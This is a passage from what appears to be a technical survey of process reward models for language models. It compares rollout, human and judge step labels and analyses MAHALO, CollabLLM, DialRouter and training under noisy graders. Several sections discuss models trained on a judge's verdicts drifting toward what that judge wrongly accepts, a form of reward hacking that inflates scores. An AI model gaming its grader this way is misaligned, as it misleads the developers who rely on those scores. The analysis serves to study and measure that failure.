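| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels did best on grade-school problems but far worse than the others on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the Qwen rollouts passed only 41.3% of sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the judge-trained PRM and 87.3% for the human-trained one. It also found the first error in only 12.7% of faulty solutions. This is probably because completers often fail on hard problems even after sound steps, so the PRM learns to give those steps low scores.

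On the Qwen data, the judge was a different model from the completers, so the rollout and judge labels differ in more than method. The human labels cover different responses, so their lead may be partly due to the data. But PRM800K, the human-labelled set, is less than a third the size of the Qwen data and contains only MATH problems, which makes its lead on the olympiad sets more striking.

A PRM trained on a judge's labels also performs worse than the judge. Zheng and colleagues had tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on ProcessBench, giving it only the problem and the solution. It scored 61.2 by majority vote over eight runs, while the PRM trained on its labels scored 46.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9 in a single run, so a better judge can improve direct grading a lot.

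### Why best-of-8 reverses the ranking

In the best-of-8 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct writes eight solutions to each problem and the PRM picks the one with the highest product of step scores. The reversed ranking is weak evidence for rollouts, because the scores for rollout and human labels differ by only one point on the Qwen team's seven benchmarks, and choosing the most common answer without a PRM gives 66.2%, better than all four PRMs.

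There are still reasons to expect a reversal. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so a PRM loses points if it rejects a correct answer because of a flawed step, but not if it overlooks the flaw. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions with correct answers and flawed steps. Averaged over the four sources, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, and the PRM trained on PRM800K located it in 38.2%.

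Some PRMs behave much like graders of the final answer. Four publicly released PRMs gave their lowest step score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of responses.

How well a PRM selects answers also depends on how a developer combines its step scores. Suppose a solution to a hard problem has four sound steps, and V rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.8 and 1 as the solution gets closer to the answer. The product is only 0.12, but the last score, 1, already takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on rollouts, but worse for those trained on human or judge labels. The figures in the table use the product, so they may understate how well the rollout-trained PRMs can select answers.

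### Is V the wrong target?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM should assess the current step, while a value model predicts whether the solution will succeed. On this view, rollouts produce training data for a value model, and training a PRM on that data causes many of its errors.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, instead define the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the solution so far. They do so because a PRM guiding a search has only the prefix to work from, and a prefix with no visible error can still fail to lead to a correct answer. If this probability, V, is the target, sampling noise is the main flaw in labels based on exactly checked answers, and the PRM can take this noise into account.

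Their PRM predicts a mean success rate, μ, and a concentration, κ, which indicates how reliable that prediction is. Together these define a probability distribution for V with standard deviation

√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

With μ = 0.5, a κ of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.25, and a κ of 99 gives 0.05. Training maximises the probability of the observed count, such as 5 successes out of 16, instead of treating 5/16 as the true value. With four base models, this training method improved best-of-16 accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points over an ordinary PRM trained on the same rollouts.

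V is better suited to guiding a search than to finding errors in a proof. Even for search, V is specific to one completer, and Zheng and colleagues point out that the labels may give little information about steps written by other models.

Some methods use the change in V instead of its level. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *StepWiser* that the any-success label treats a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. One of their alternatives divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and labels the step positive only if the ratio is above a threshold. Sun and colleagues instead compare with the success rate from the question alone, and use expert labels to set their threshold. Such ratios are less useful for detecting bad steps that the completer easily fixes, because the ratio stays close to 1.

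### Grading steps directly when solutions correct themselves

Reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and start again. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, found that existing PRMs handle such solutions badly. They compared error-free solutions with ones that corrected an earlier mistake, all with correct final answers. A Qwen PRM recognised 98% of the error-free solutions as correct and 88% of the corrected ones, while a Math-Shepherd PRM recognised 79% and 27%.

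To create training data, Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model grade each step, labelling it incorrect if it built on an earlier mistake and correct if it fixed the mistake or started a new, error-free approach. They compared these labels with any-success labels from eight completions per step on the same solutions, which contained about a million steps.

The PRM trained on direct labels was better at picking solutions. Its lead was 1.8 to 3.4 points on candidates from a Qwen model and 7.8 to 9.4 points on candidates from a Llama model, depending on the number of candidates. In the Qwen team's test, by contrast, rollout labels were slightly ahead. Long solutions that correct themselves are hard to label with rollouts, because completers trained to reason this way also repair errors in the steps they are supposed to test.

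The rollouts took about 23,040 hours on A100 GPUs, or roughly 83 seconds of GPU time per step. Their labels also depended heavily on the completer. When Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two different completers, the labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and they matched less often in longer solutions.

A direct judge may also need a reference answer or other guidance. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for several subjects, tested its labelling model with a simpler prompt, without the reference answer or the definitions of step types. The agreement rate fell from 83% to 7% for solutions that the original labeller had marked correct, and from 70% to 62% for those it had marked incorrect. Because the prompt left out both the answer and the definitions, the missing answer may not explain the whole drop. But the test shows that direct grading isn't necessarily independent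 of known answers.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Rollouts and direct judges have different weaknesses, so Zhang and colleagues combined them. They kept a response only if both methods placed the first error at the same step, or if neither found an error. About 40% of the 860,000 responses passed this filter. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on these responses did much better than one trained on all the rollout labels and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, but the best-of-8 results hardly changed.

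The filter also affected which kind of label worked best. On a larger set of three million samples, any-success and fractional labels gave similar results before filtering. After filtering left 1.5 million samples, any-success labels were clearly better. Zhang and colleagues say one reason is that fractional labels give many sound steps a value below 1, which makes them harder to distinguish from faulty steps. On the unfiltered data, results got worse each time they raised the number of successes a step needed for a positive label.

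The team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3. The smaller model also reached 67.6% in best-of-8, compared with 66.2% for choosing the most common answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found Qwen's PRM the strongest overall on ProcessBench and attributed this to its large-scale step supervision. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low in the same comparison.

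### Where rollouts place the first error

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, studied errors in rollout labels by comparing them with the expert labels on ProcessBench. Four completers wrote eight completions for each step, and *SCAN* took the first step with no successful completions as the predicted error. If this step comes before the true error, the completer has underestimated a correct step, and if it comes after, the completer has repaired the true error and so overestimated the incorrect step.

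Ding and colleagues sorted the results by how often each completer solved the problem from the question alone, which they call its self-confidence. They estimated this from sixteen completions.

- Underestimates clustered where self-confidence was low, since a completer that can't solve a problem also fails after sound steps.
- With the stronger Qwen completer, overestimates clustered where self-confidence was high. With Llama, they were spread more evenly.
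- Accurate labels were most common where self-confidence was high. When rollouts misplaced an error there, they usually put it slightly too late.

The SCAN method uses this pattern to repair the labels. It drops problems that the completer rarely solves. For the remaining problems, it treats responses with correct answers as fully correct, without labelling each step. For faulty responses, it gives fractional labels to the two steps before the predicted error, since the true error is often there. Each fractional label is the completer's success rate from that step divided by its self-confidence, which is its success rate on the whole problem, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the completer solves the problem half the time and succeeds from a step 37.5% of the time, that step's label is 0.75.

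In a test on ProcessBench, the share of wrong labels fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A PRM trained on 197,000 repaired samples scored an F1 of 59.1. Ding and colleagues compare this with the 19.9 that the untrained base model scored when prompted to find errors, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the repairs. A better test compared two sets of 100,000 samples, both filtered by the same judge, QwQ-32B. F1 was 52.5 without SCAN's repairs and 60.8 with them.

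SCAN's average is higher than the 56.5 scored by the PRM trained on human labels, but the advantage comes from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, SCAN scored 45.9 compared with 50.7 for the human-label PRM, and it marked only 47.8% of the sound solutions as correct. The method can't find errors in responses that reach the right answer, since it labels all their steps as correct.

### Discounting completions that repair the step

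Xie and colleagues deal with overestimates by having a language model check whether a later step in each successful completion explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the fraction problem from the beginning, where three of eight completions fixed the badly expanded bracket, the label would fall from 3/8 to 0.

The resulting labels were compared with human labels on part of PRM800K, using any-success labels from completers of several sizes. A 7-billion-parameter model checked for corrections. F1 here measures the accuracy of the labels, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench scores.

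| Completer | Accuracy, plain rollouts | Accuracy, repairs discounted | F1, plain rollouts | F1, repairs discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 66.9% | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.3% | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 68.2% | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 67.8% | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 66.7% | 0.549 | 0.680 |

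Discounting repairs improved the labels for every completer, but about three in ten were still wrong. To correct more of them, Xie and colleagues used noise-aware training. They trained a PRM on the labels and had it score the same steps. They then replaced the label with the score wherever the two differed by more than a threshold, and trained the PRM again. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

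On ProcessBench, average F1 rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with repairs discounted and 57.4 after noise-aware training. In one solution, a step wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The PRM trained on plain labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 35.8. In another solution, the score for a step that correctly converts a number from base 3 rose from 40.3 to 89.1.

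### Steps with few successes

Li and colleagues found signs that steps with only a few successful completions get the least reliable positive labels. When selecting training data, they therefore favoured solutions that contain both correct and incorrect steps and whose correct steps have high success rates. PRMs trained on a tenth of the data, selected this way, performed as well as PRMs trained on the full dataset. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the performance of trained PRMs, not from people checking those positive labels.

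The result does not necessarily conflict with the Qwen team's finding that a single success should be enough for a positive label, because Zhang and colleagues changed weak positives to negatives, while Li and colleagues left out many of the solutions that contained them. On a hard problem, a sound step can easily have only one successful rollout in eight, and labelling it incorrect adds an error. Leaving out doubtful steps is probably safer than reversing their labels.

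### Do stronger completers give better labels?

A stronger completer does not always produce better labels, because it also repairs more bad steps. In *Athena*'s test on 50 PRM800K problems, labels from Mistral-7B were 78.2% accurate, compared with 83.4% for those from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Xie and colleagues found that going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy by only about two points, and that a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters beat all three general models.

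Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problem. A completer that solves nearly every problem can recover from almost any mistake, while one that solves almost none makes every step look bad.

Using two completers improves label accuracy more than making one stronger. When *Athena* kept only the steps on which its weak and strong completers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.1%. The three accuracy figures imply that the completers agreed on about 70% of steps, because exactly one of them must be right whenever they disagree. Both completers were wrong on the remaining errors, which make up about 4% of all steps.

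### What a fallible judge would add

None of these studies replaced the exact checker with a judge, so we have to infer a judge's effect from their methods and the formula W = f + JV. Several of the repairs use success rates to decide which labels to trust, and a judge can distort those rates.

SCAN's self-confidence would become W computed from the question alone. Suppose a completer solves a problem only 5% of the time, and the judge has a t of 0.9 and an f of 0.6. W is then 0.615, so a problem that SCAN should drop looks moderately easy. After a fatal mistake, W only falls to 0.6, and dividing this by 0.615 gives the bad step a label of about 0.98.

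False positives would also push the predicted error later. With an f of 0.1 and eight completions, the any-success label passes 57% of hopeless steps. If the solution is long enough and has no recoveries, an average of 1.3 hopeless steps would pass before one had no accepted completions. The Qwen team's advice to accept a step after a single success therefore depends on having an exact checker.

Measuring the change in success across a step would work better, but only against errors that affect the prefixes before and after the step equally. This comparison fails when the step itself misleads the judge. In the tenant example, suppose V was 0.5 and f was 0.2 before the answer stated the false deadline. The false claim lowers V to 0.2 but raises W from 0.50 to 0.64, so the step appears to help.

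Discounting repaired completions should be least affected by using a model as the grader, since a model can detect that a later step corrects an earlier one even if it doesn't know the answer. But this only removes successes that come from repairs. In the fraction problem, none of the five completions that the mistaken judge accepted contains a correction, so the label stays at 0.625.

Noise-aware training should still remove scattered errors, because a PRM can learn a pattern that contradicts a few random labels. But if the judge makes the same mistake throughout the data, the PRM will probably learn it, and its scores will then agree with the wrong labels. The reliability estimate from Li, Huang and colleagues has a similar limit, because it would measure how precisely the PRM can predict W and could be high for a step that the judge always gets wrong.

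*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, however, trains a PRM without step labels or known answers. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step, and scores several solutions together. On ProcessBench, its accuracy was up to 15 points higher than that of the same model judging each solution separately. Some open-ended systems also skip rollouts and grade steps directly.

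The agreement filter would be much weaker if the same judge both graded the completions and read the steps, because one misconception about a step could affect both labels. In the Qwen team's version, the rollout labels also draw on the known answer, which the judge doesn't have.

Suppose half of all steps are faulty, and each method passes 90% of sound steps and 30% of faulty ones:

| How the two methods' errors are related | Steps on which they agree | Faulty steps among those both pass |
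|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 10% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 85% | 19% |
| Identical | 100% | 25% |

If both methods make identical errors, keeping only the labels they agree on doesn't improve accuracy, because either method alone would also be wrong about 25% of the steps it passes. The filter would even look better, because more labels would survive. A real judge would fall somewhere between identical and independent errors, since completions sometimes expose a mistake that it missed in the step. Using different models for the two roles should help, though less than if their errors were independent, because models from different companies share many mistakes.

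## Systems that label steps with judge-graded rollouts

MAHALO, a system that Shen and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses judge-graded rollouts in their simplest form. Other systems apply the idea more loosely, to estimate the value of a single reply in a conversation or to guide an agent's search through a codebase.

### How MAHALO labels steps

MAHALO trains a model for several goals at once. One goal is for solutions to mathematics problems to be engaging as well as correct, so that a reader can follow and learn from them. No program can check whether a solution is engaging. But a written solution has clear steps, and a model can finish it with little compute, so Shen and colleagues use rollouts, in what they call "Case A".

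Shen and colleagues first had a model write four solutions to each of 50 problems, and annotators marked each of the 200 solutions as engaging or not. The researchers then calibrated a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which agreed with the annotators 75.8% of the time. Calibration here appears to mean finding instructions that reproduce the human ratings, not estimating t and f and correcting for them.

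With 200 solutions, sampling error alone gives the 75.8% figure a 95% interval of about 70% to 82%. Shen and colleagues also report no separate test set for this judge. They held out 80 items for another judge, which graded tutoring dialogues, and its accuracy fell from 80% on the calibration items to 66% on the held-out ones.

The 200 solutions were probably easier to tell apart than ordinary ones. The model wrote half of them under instructions to use "intuitive explanations, relatable examples" and clear language, and the other half under instructions to use formal notation and explain little. The judge's instructions list almost the same features as signs of an engaging or unengaging solution, so the test partly measures whether the judge can detect which instructions produced each solution. Its accuracy could be lower on solutions written without either set of instructions.

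The completer continued from each step to a full solution eight times, and the step was labelled engaging if the judge accepted more than four of the solutions. This produced 11,800 step labels, which implies about 94,400 completions. The judge probably graded the completions one at a time, because its instructions have room for only one problem and one solution. However, Shen and colleagues write that it scored "every completion batch". If it had read all eight completions for a step together, its verdicts would have depended on one another.

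The judge is also instructed to ignore correctness, so a step with an algebra mistake can earn a positive label. Step quality here can only mean how engaging the step itself is, which nobody rated. The annotators saw whole solutions, so even a perfect judge would not have closed the gap between V and step quality.

### What the PRM's 92.5% measures

Shen and colleagues trained a PRM on these labels, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, and report an evaluation accuracy of 92.5%. The only step labels they describe are the judge's, so although this figure seems to exceed the judge's own accuracy, it appears to measure how well the PRM predicts the judge's labels rather than how well it agrees with people. The tutoring data show the same pattern: the judge matched students' ratings 66% of the time on new items, and the PRM trained on its labels scored 81%.

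The 92.5% does show that the labels can be predicted from the text of the prefix. If the judge's errors were symmetric and independent, as in the earlier calculation, a step whose completions are all engaging would get a positive label only 90% of the time, and no PRM could predict the exceptions. A step with no engaging completions would get a negative label 98% of the time. A PRM could therefore reach 92.5% overall only if nearly every step had a V close to 0 or 1.

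That is possible, since a model tends to keep the style of the text it continues. The other explanation is that the judge makes the same mistake on most completions from the same prefix. Shared errors make labels easier to predict without making them more accurate, so a high score for the PRM is not evidence against such errors.

### What the PRM changed

Shen and colleagues used the PRM to guide Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it wrote. At each step, the model generated five candidates, and the program kept the one with the highest PRM score. The share of solutions judged engaging rose from 0.51 to 0.72, while final-answer accuracy hardly changed (0.69 and 0.70).

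Telling the model to be engaging worked almost as well. The table compares the two approaches and includes a version of the model that Shen and colleagues had trained for both accuracy and engagement. The engagement training used pairs of whole solutions, one that the judge preferred and one that it did not.

| | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to be engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.51 | 0.70 |
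| Original model, guided by the PRM | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Trained model | 0.87 | – |
| Trained model, guided by the PRM | 0.68 | 0.91 |

For the original model, the PRM added about 0.2 with either set of instructions. At least by the judge's standard, the step labels therefore contained information that a single sentence of instruction did not.

With ordinary instructions, adding the PRM lowered the trained model's score from 0.87 to 0.68. The main results compare the 0.87 with a score of 0.91, but those two runs differ in their instructions as well as in whether they used the PRM. The drop may have occurred because V depends on the completer. If the completions used for the labels came from the original model, the PRM may have learned little about how to rank steps written by a model that already writes engagingly.

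Shen and colleagues also tested how much an unreliable PRM would matter by replacing its choice with a random candidate some of the time. When they did this half the time, engagement was 0.60, which they describe as retaining 83% of the original score. But the model scores 0.51 with no PRM, so the gain over that baseline fell by 59%. Random picks also simulate only scattered errors, whereas a PRM that has learned a judge's consistent mistake would choose the wrong candidate every time that mistake was relevant.

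### When the labelling judge also scores the result

The Qwen judge both labelled the steps and scored the finished solutions, which makes the result circular. If the judge accepts any solution that opens with a cheerful remark, whether or not the explanation is clear, then steps with cheerful remarks get positive labels, the PRM selects them, and the judge counts the resulting solutions as successes. The score alone can't show whether it rose because V in the formula for W rose, or because the PRM steered the model towards solutions that the judge wrongly accepts.

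Shen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o grade solutions to 500 problems under the same instructions. It accepted 81.1% of the original model's solutions and 89.9% of the PRM-guided ones. This gain of 8.7 points is less than half the 20.5-point gain measured with the Qwen judge.

However, GPT-4o accepted more solutions from the start, so there was less room for improvement. The share of solutions it rejected fell by 46%, and the share the Qwen judge rejected fell by 42%. The two judges agree well on this measure, and the improvement is not specific to one model. But both judges followed the same list of criteria, and the audits above found that models from different companies make many of the same errors.

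Three human annotators also graded the original and trained models' solutions to 100 problems, but they did not check the PRM. The training pairs for engagement came from the judge's verdicts on whole solutions, so the annotators' grades test the judge and not the step labels.

| Grader | Original model, engaging | Trained model, engaging | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge | 46% | 85% | 39 |
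| Annotator 1 | 39% | 68% | 29 |
| Annotator 2 | 62% | 91% | 29 |
| Annotator 3 | 80% | 94% | 14 |
| Majority of annotators | 64% | 87% | 23 |

All three annotators preferred the trained model. The judge agreed with their majority on 77% of the 200 solutions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.45, a level usually called moderate.

We can calculate the judge's error rates from these totals. The majority accepted 151 solutions, the judge accepted 131, and they disagreed on 46. The judge must therefore have accepted 118 of the 151 engaging solutions and 13 of the other 49, so t is 0.78, f is 0.27 and J is 0.52. The errors are nearly symmetric and would put the cut-off for a majority label at V = 0.45, close to the 0.5 for an exact checker.

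The gains are less reassuring, because the judge's error rates must differ between the two models. If t and f were the same for both, the judge's errors would shrink the difference between the models, and a real gain of 23 points would look like about 12. The gain under the judge's grades was 39 points. The judge was much stricter than the annotators about the original model (46% accepted against 64%) but accepted nearly the same share as they did for the trained one (85% against 87%).

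A likely reason is that training on the judge's verdicts moved the solutions towards whatever the judge accepts, including features that matter less to people. The size of the exaggeration is uncertain because the sample is small and the annotators' acceptance rates for the original model ranged from 39% to 80%. Its direction is what one would expect when a judge grades a model trained on that judge's verdicts. The exaggeration also means that a developer could not safely correct MAHALO's step labels with a single t and f.

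A result like MAHALO's shows that the method is usable. A small team produced thousands of step labels from 200 human ratings, a PRM learned to predict them, and a second judge also preferred the solutions the PRM selected. This doesn't establish that the labels track step quality, because guided decoding only needs the PRM to favour the better candidates among five slightly more often than chance, and labels with many errors can train a PRM to do that.

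A direct check would not have taken much more work. Having people grade all eight completions from each of 50 prefixes would take 400 ratings, twice as many as Shen and colleagues collected for calibration. Comparing the human-graded majority label for each prefix with the judge's would expose shared errors. Having people rate the 50 steps themselves would show how far V is from step quality.

### Valuing a reply through simulated conversations

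*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) treats each reply in a conversation as a step. Continuing the conversation requires a user, so a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays that part. To value a reply, the method runs the conversation for up to two more turns and grades the result. It does this three times and averages the grades.

The judge supplies only part of the grade, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the assistant engages with the user. Another part compares the outcome with a reference, using a document's similarity to a target article, code's performance in tests, or the correctness of a mathematics answer. A penalty discourages long conversations. Averaging the grade over three completions gives a graded version of the fractional label, which uses eight.

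Wu and colleagues used these values to train Llama-3.1-8B. These are the results for one version, which they trained by repeatedly comparing better and worse replies:

| Measure | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Document editing: similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 36.8 |
| Document editing: interactivity, scored by a judge | 46 | 92 |
| Coding: tests passed | 9.3% | 13.0% |
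| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 16.5% |

The judge's score for document editing doubled, while similarity to the target rose by 14%. The two scales are not comparable. However, the training reward also included an interactivity score, so the larger improvement is open to the same doubt as MAHALO's. The other three measures rely on references or tests and are much harder to inflate.

CollabLLM also compares looking ahead with grading a reply immediately. Wu and colleagues trained another model with the same reward components but no simulated turns. On document editing, the models trained with simulated turns did better on similarity, length and interactivity.

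A rollout can credit a step whose benefit comes later, which a grade for the task result so far cannot do. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the code immediately but also removes common words, which the user didn't want. Another asks which tool to use and how to handle errors. Judged on the task alone, both replies score zero, the first because its code is wrong and the second because it contains no code. Two simulated turns later, the second conversation has produced a correct function.

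Wu and colleagues then tested the trained model with 201 people, who each wrote a document with an assistant's help. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and people took 10.4% less time. This is good evidence that the training worked. However, the study compared the trained model only with the original model and with the same original model instructed to ask more questions. Neither was trained on immediate grades, so the study can't show how much the simulated turns contributed, or whether the value assigned to any single reply was right.

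*From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes DialRouter, which chooses which of several language models answers each turn of a conversation. Its training labels come from longer simulations, in which a tree search tries different models and continues the conversation with a simulated user. A judge awards 1, 0.5 or 0 points for each item on a checklist of what the user wants. The search labels each turn with the choice that led to the most points, and a small model learns to imitate those choices.

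With three Qwen models to choose from, DialRouter fulfilled an average of 83.3% of the checklist items. The best single model reached 77.6%, and a version of DialRouter trained to pick the model whose immediate reply scored highest reached 79.8%, so looking ahead again worked better than grading the reply alone. However, Qwen3-Max both played the user and awarded the points during labelling, and success was measured by the same kind of checklist score. Labels based on simulated conversations should be better at predicting scores in the same simulation, but these results don't show whether they are also better for real users.

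### What a simulated user adds to the error

With simulated users, a third gap separates the label from what the developer wants to know. Let V be the success rate with real users and V′ the success rate with simulated ones. The judge's acceptance rate then differs from V by

W − V = (W − V′) + (V′ − V)

The first difference comes from the judge and the second from the simulator. Simulating more conversations doesn't reduce either one, and a perfect judge would remove only the first.

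For example, suppose one reply drafts a letter immediately and another first asks the user three questions. With real users, the draft leads to a good letter 60% of the time and the questions 50% of the time, because some people lose patience and leave. A simulated user answers everything, so in simulation the success rates are 50% for the draft and 80% for the questions. The labels would therefore favour the questions even if the judge made no errors, although the draft works better for real users.

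To make their simulated users less cooperative, Wu and colleagues instruct them to make vague requests, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. But for document editing, the simulator also receives the finished target article, so it can answer any question about tone, length or content. Wu and colleagues observe that real users sometimes start with only an imprecise idea of what they need. A clarifying question may therefore look more useful in simulation than it is in practice. One complaint in the user study was that the trained assistant asked for information the person had already given.

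The judge and the simulator can also make the same errors. If one model fills both roles, as in DialRouter, the simulated user may miss a wrong answer and end the conversation satisfied, and the judge may then award the point because it misses the same error.

### Judge scores in a tree search

An agent can also use rollout values to choose where to look next. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent called RepoSearch-R1 to answer questions about software projects. Each step consists of a short piece of reasoning, a command such as a keyword search, and the command's result. From each point, the agent generates two alternatives for the next step. Before the agent generates the second, the program shows it the first and adds a message that the agent may have made a mistake.

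When a run ends in an answer, a judge compares the answer with a reference and scores its completeness from 1 to 100. The program converts the score to one of five levels (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1) and adds it to the total of every step on the path. A step's value is the average of these converted scores over all runs that passed through it. The search favours steps with high values and gives a bonus to steps it has rarely tried. This bonus shrinks as the search goes on.

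These values are rough because each question gets only eight runs. With two alternatives at each point, a first step receives about four runs on average and a second step about two. The values affect training only indirectly, by determining which runs the agent generates. The reward goes to whole runs and depends on the final answer, apart from a small adjustment for successful commands.

Li and colleagues use levels because a judge can't reliably distinguish a score of 45 from one of 55. This reduces noise for some scores but increases it for others. In the audits above, repeated scores for one item had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levels lower this only to about 0.04 for an answer in the middle of a level. They raise it to 0.10 for an answer on the border between two levels, because the result jumps between, say, 0.6 and 0.8.

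Training with RepoSearch-R1 raised the completeness score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 0.528 to 0.631. Search-R1, a similar training method without the tree search, reached 0.622. The difference equals seven of 170 answers moving up one level. It is also much smaller than the swings during training: RepoSearch-R1 scored 0.631 after 80 training steps, 0.578 after 120 and 0.621 after 124. RepoSearch-R1 reached its best score sooner than Search-R1, but this is also weak evidence that the tree search helps, because the scores varied this much and were measured about 40 steps apart.

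A language model also scored these final results, using the same method that supplied the training reward. Li and colleagues report no comparison with human grades. They warn that a model may learn to score higher with the judge without becoming more accurate, and they recommend human review or several judges. The reference answers give some protection, because the judge does not rely only on its own assessment of what a complete answer contains.

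*Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses rollout averages directly for training. It trains three models that work in sequence: one extracts facts from a long history, one summarises them, and one answers questions. Each output is credited with the average final reward of several continuations sampled from it. The reward is based on comparing the answers with known ones, so the method is closer to ordinary rollout labelling, except that a step is a model's entire output. On a test of long conversations, the trained system answered 72% of questions correctly, compared with 67% for the best earlier method.

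### Taking step credit from the judge without completions

Some systems for open-ended tasks skip the rollouts and have the judge assign credit to each step directly. The Qwen team's comparison in mathematics gives some reason to expect this to work, since direct labels were better than rollout labels for locating errors. However, CollabLLM and DialRouter both did better by looking ahead.

MAHALO skips rollouts for tutoring, which Shen and colleagues call "Case B", because each completion would need a student. Instead, GPT-4o reads a dialogue up to one of the tutor's messages and decides whether that message is likely to get the student working. It may also use the student's actual next reply as evidence, which amounts to a single observed turn of a rollout. When a PRM trained on about 5,000 such labels guided the tutor's replies, the engagement score rose from 0.34 to 0.47. A trained PRM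 also produced that score, based on a simulated student's reply. Shen and colleagues did not label the same dialogues with rollouts, so their results don't show how much accuracy MAHALO loses by skipping them.

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search the web and write reports, and bases credit on the evidence they find. Each task comes with a list of criteria for the final report. Whenever the agent opens a page, a judge decides what new support the page provides for each criterion, beyond what the agent has already found. A page that repeats known facts earns no credit, and the search that led to a useful page shares in that page's credit. An agent with eight billion parameters trained this way averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for one trained only on the final report's grade.

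*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's internal calculations to assign credit within a response. After the judge decides whether the response meets a criterion, the method calculates how strongly each word or word fragment contributed to that verdict and divides the reward accordingly. This takes one extra pass through the judge, which is a frozen copy of the model from before training. On research questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 with this method and 65.9 with one reward for the whole response. A different, stronger model graded the test, which avoids the most direct form of circularity.

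The comparisons for Dr.Credit and Grad2Reward show that finer credit can help more than a single grade for the whole answer, but neither comparison tested credit from rollouts. In Grad2Reward, the shares add up to the judge's grade, so any error in the grade carries over in full. The text that contributed most to the grade gets the largest share, whether or not it should have. In the tenant example, that text could be the false deadline and the statute quoted to support it.

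## Experiments: training with unreliable graders

A grader's errors matter because developers use its verdicts to train models or to choose between answers. Most experiments on the effects of these errors use reinforcement learning with whole answers. A model writes several answers to each question, a grader accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. Far fewer studies have looked at errors in step labels.

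### Why the sign of J matters

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues analyse GRPO, a common training method that compares a group of the model's answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

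Let V be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The grader's average reward is then W = f + JV, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(W(1 − W)). On average, a correct answer has an advantage of (t − W)/σ and a wrong one has (f − W)/σ. Subtracting one from the other gives

advantage of being correct = (t − f)/σ = J/σ

An average update changes the log-odds of a correct answer in proportion to V(1 − V) × J/σ. Converting log-odds back to a probability brings in V(1 − V) again, so with a learning rate of η,

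rate of change of V = η × V²(1 − V)² × J/σ

Every factor except J is positive when V is between 0 and 1, so accuracy rises towards 1 if J is above 0, falls towards 0 if J is below 0, and has no tendency to move if J is 0. A question that the model never answers correctly stays at V = 0 whatever the grader does.

Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow training but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. By the formula, with symmetric errors and a J of 0.5, accuracy rises half as fast as with an exact checker when V is 0.5, and about a third as fast when V is 0.9.

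### The test on Python problems

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped verdicts at random to produce the t and f they wanted. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate problems at the first attempt. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

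| J | t | f | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
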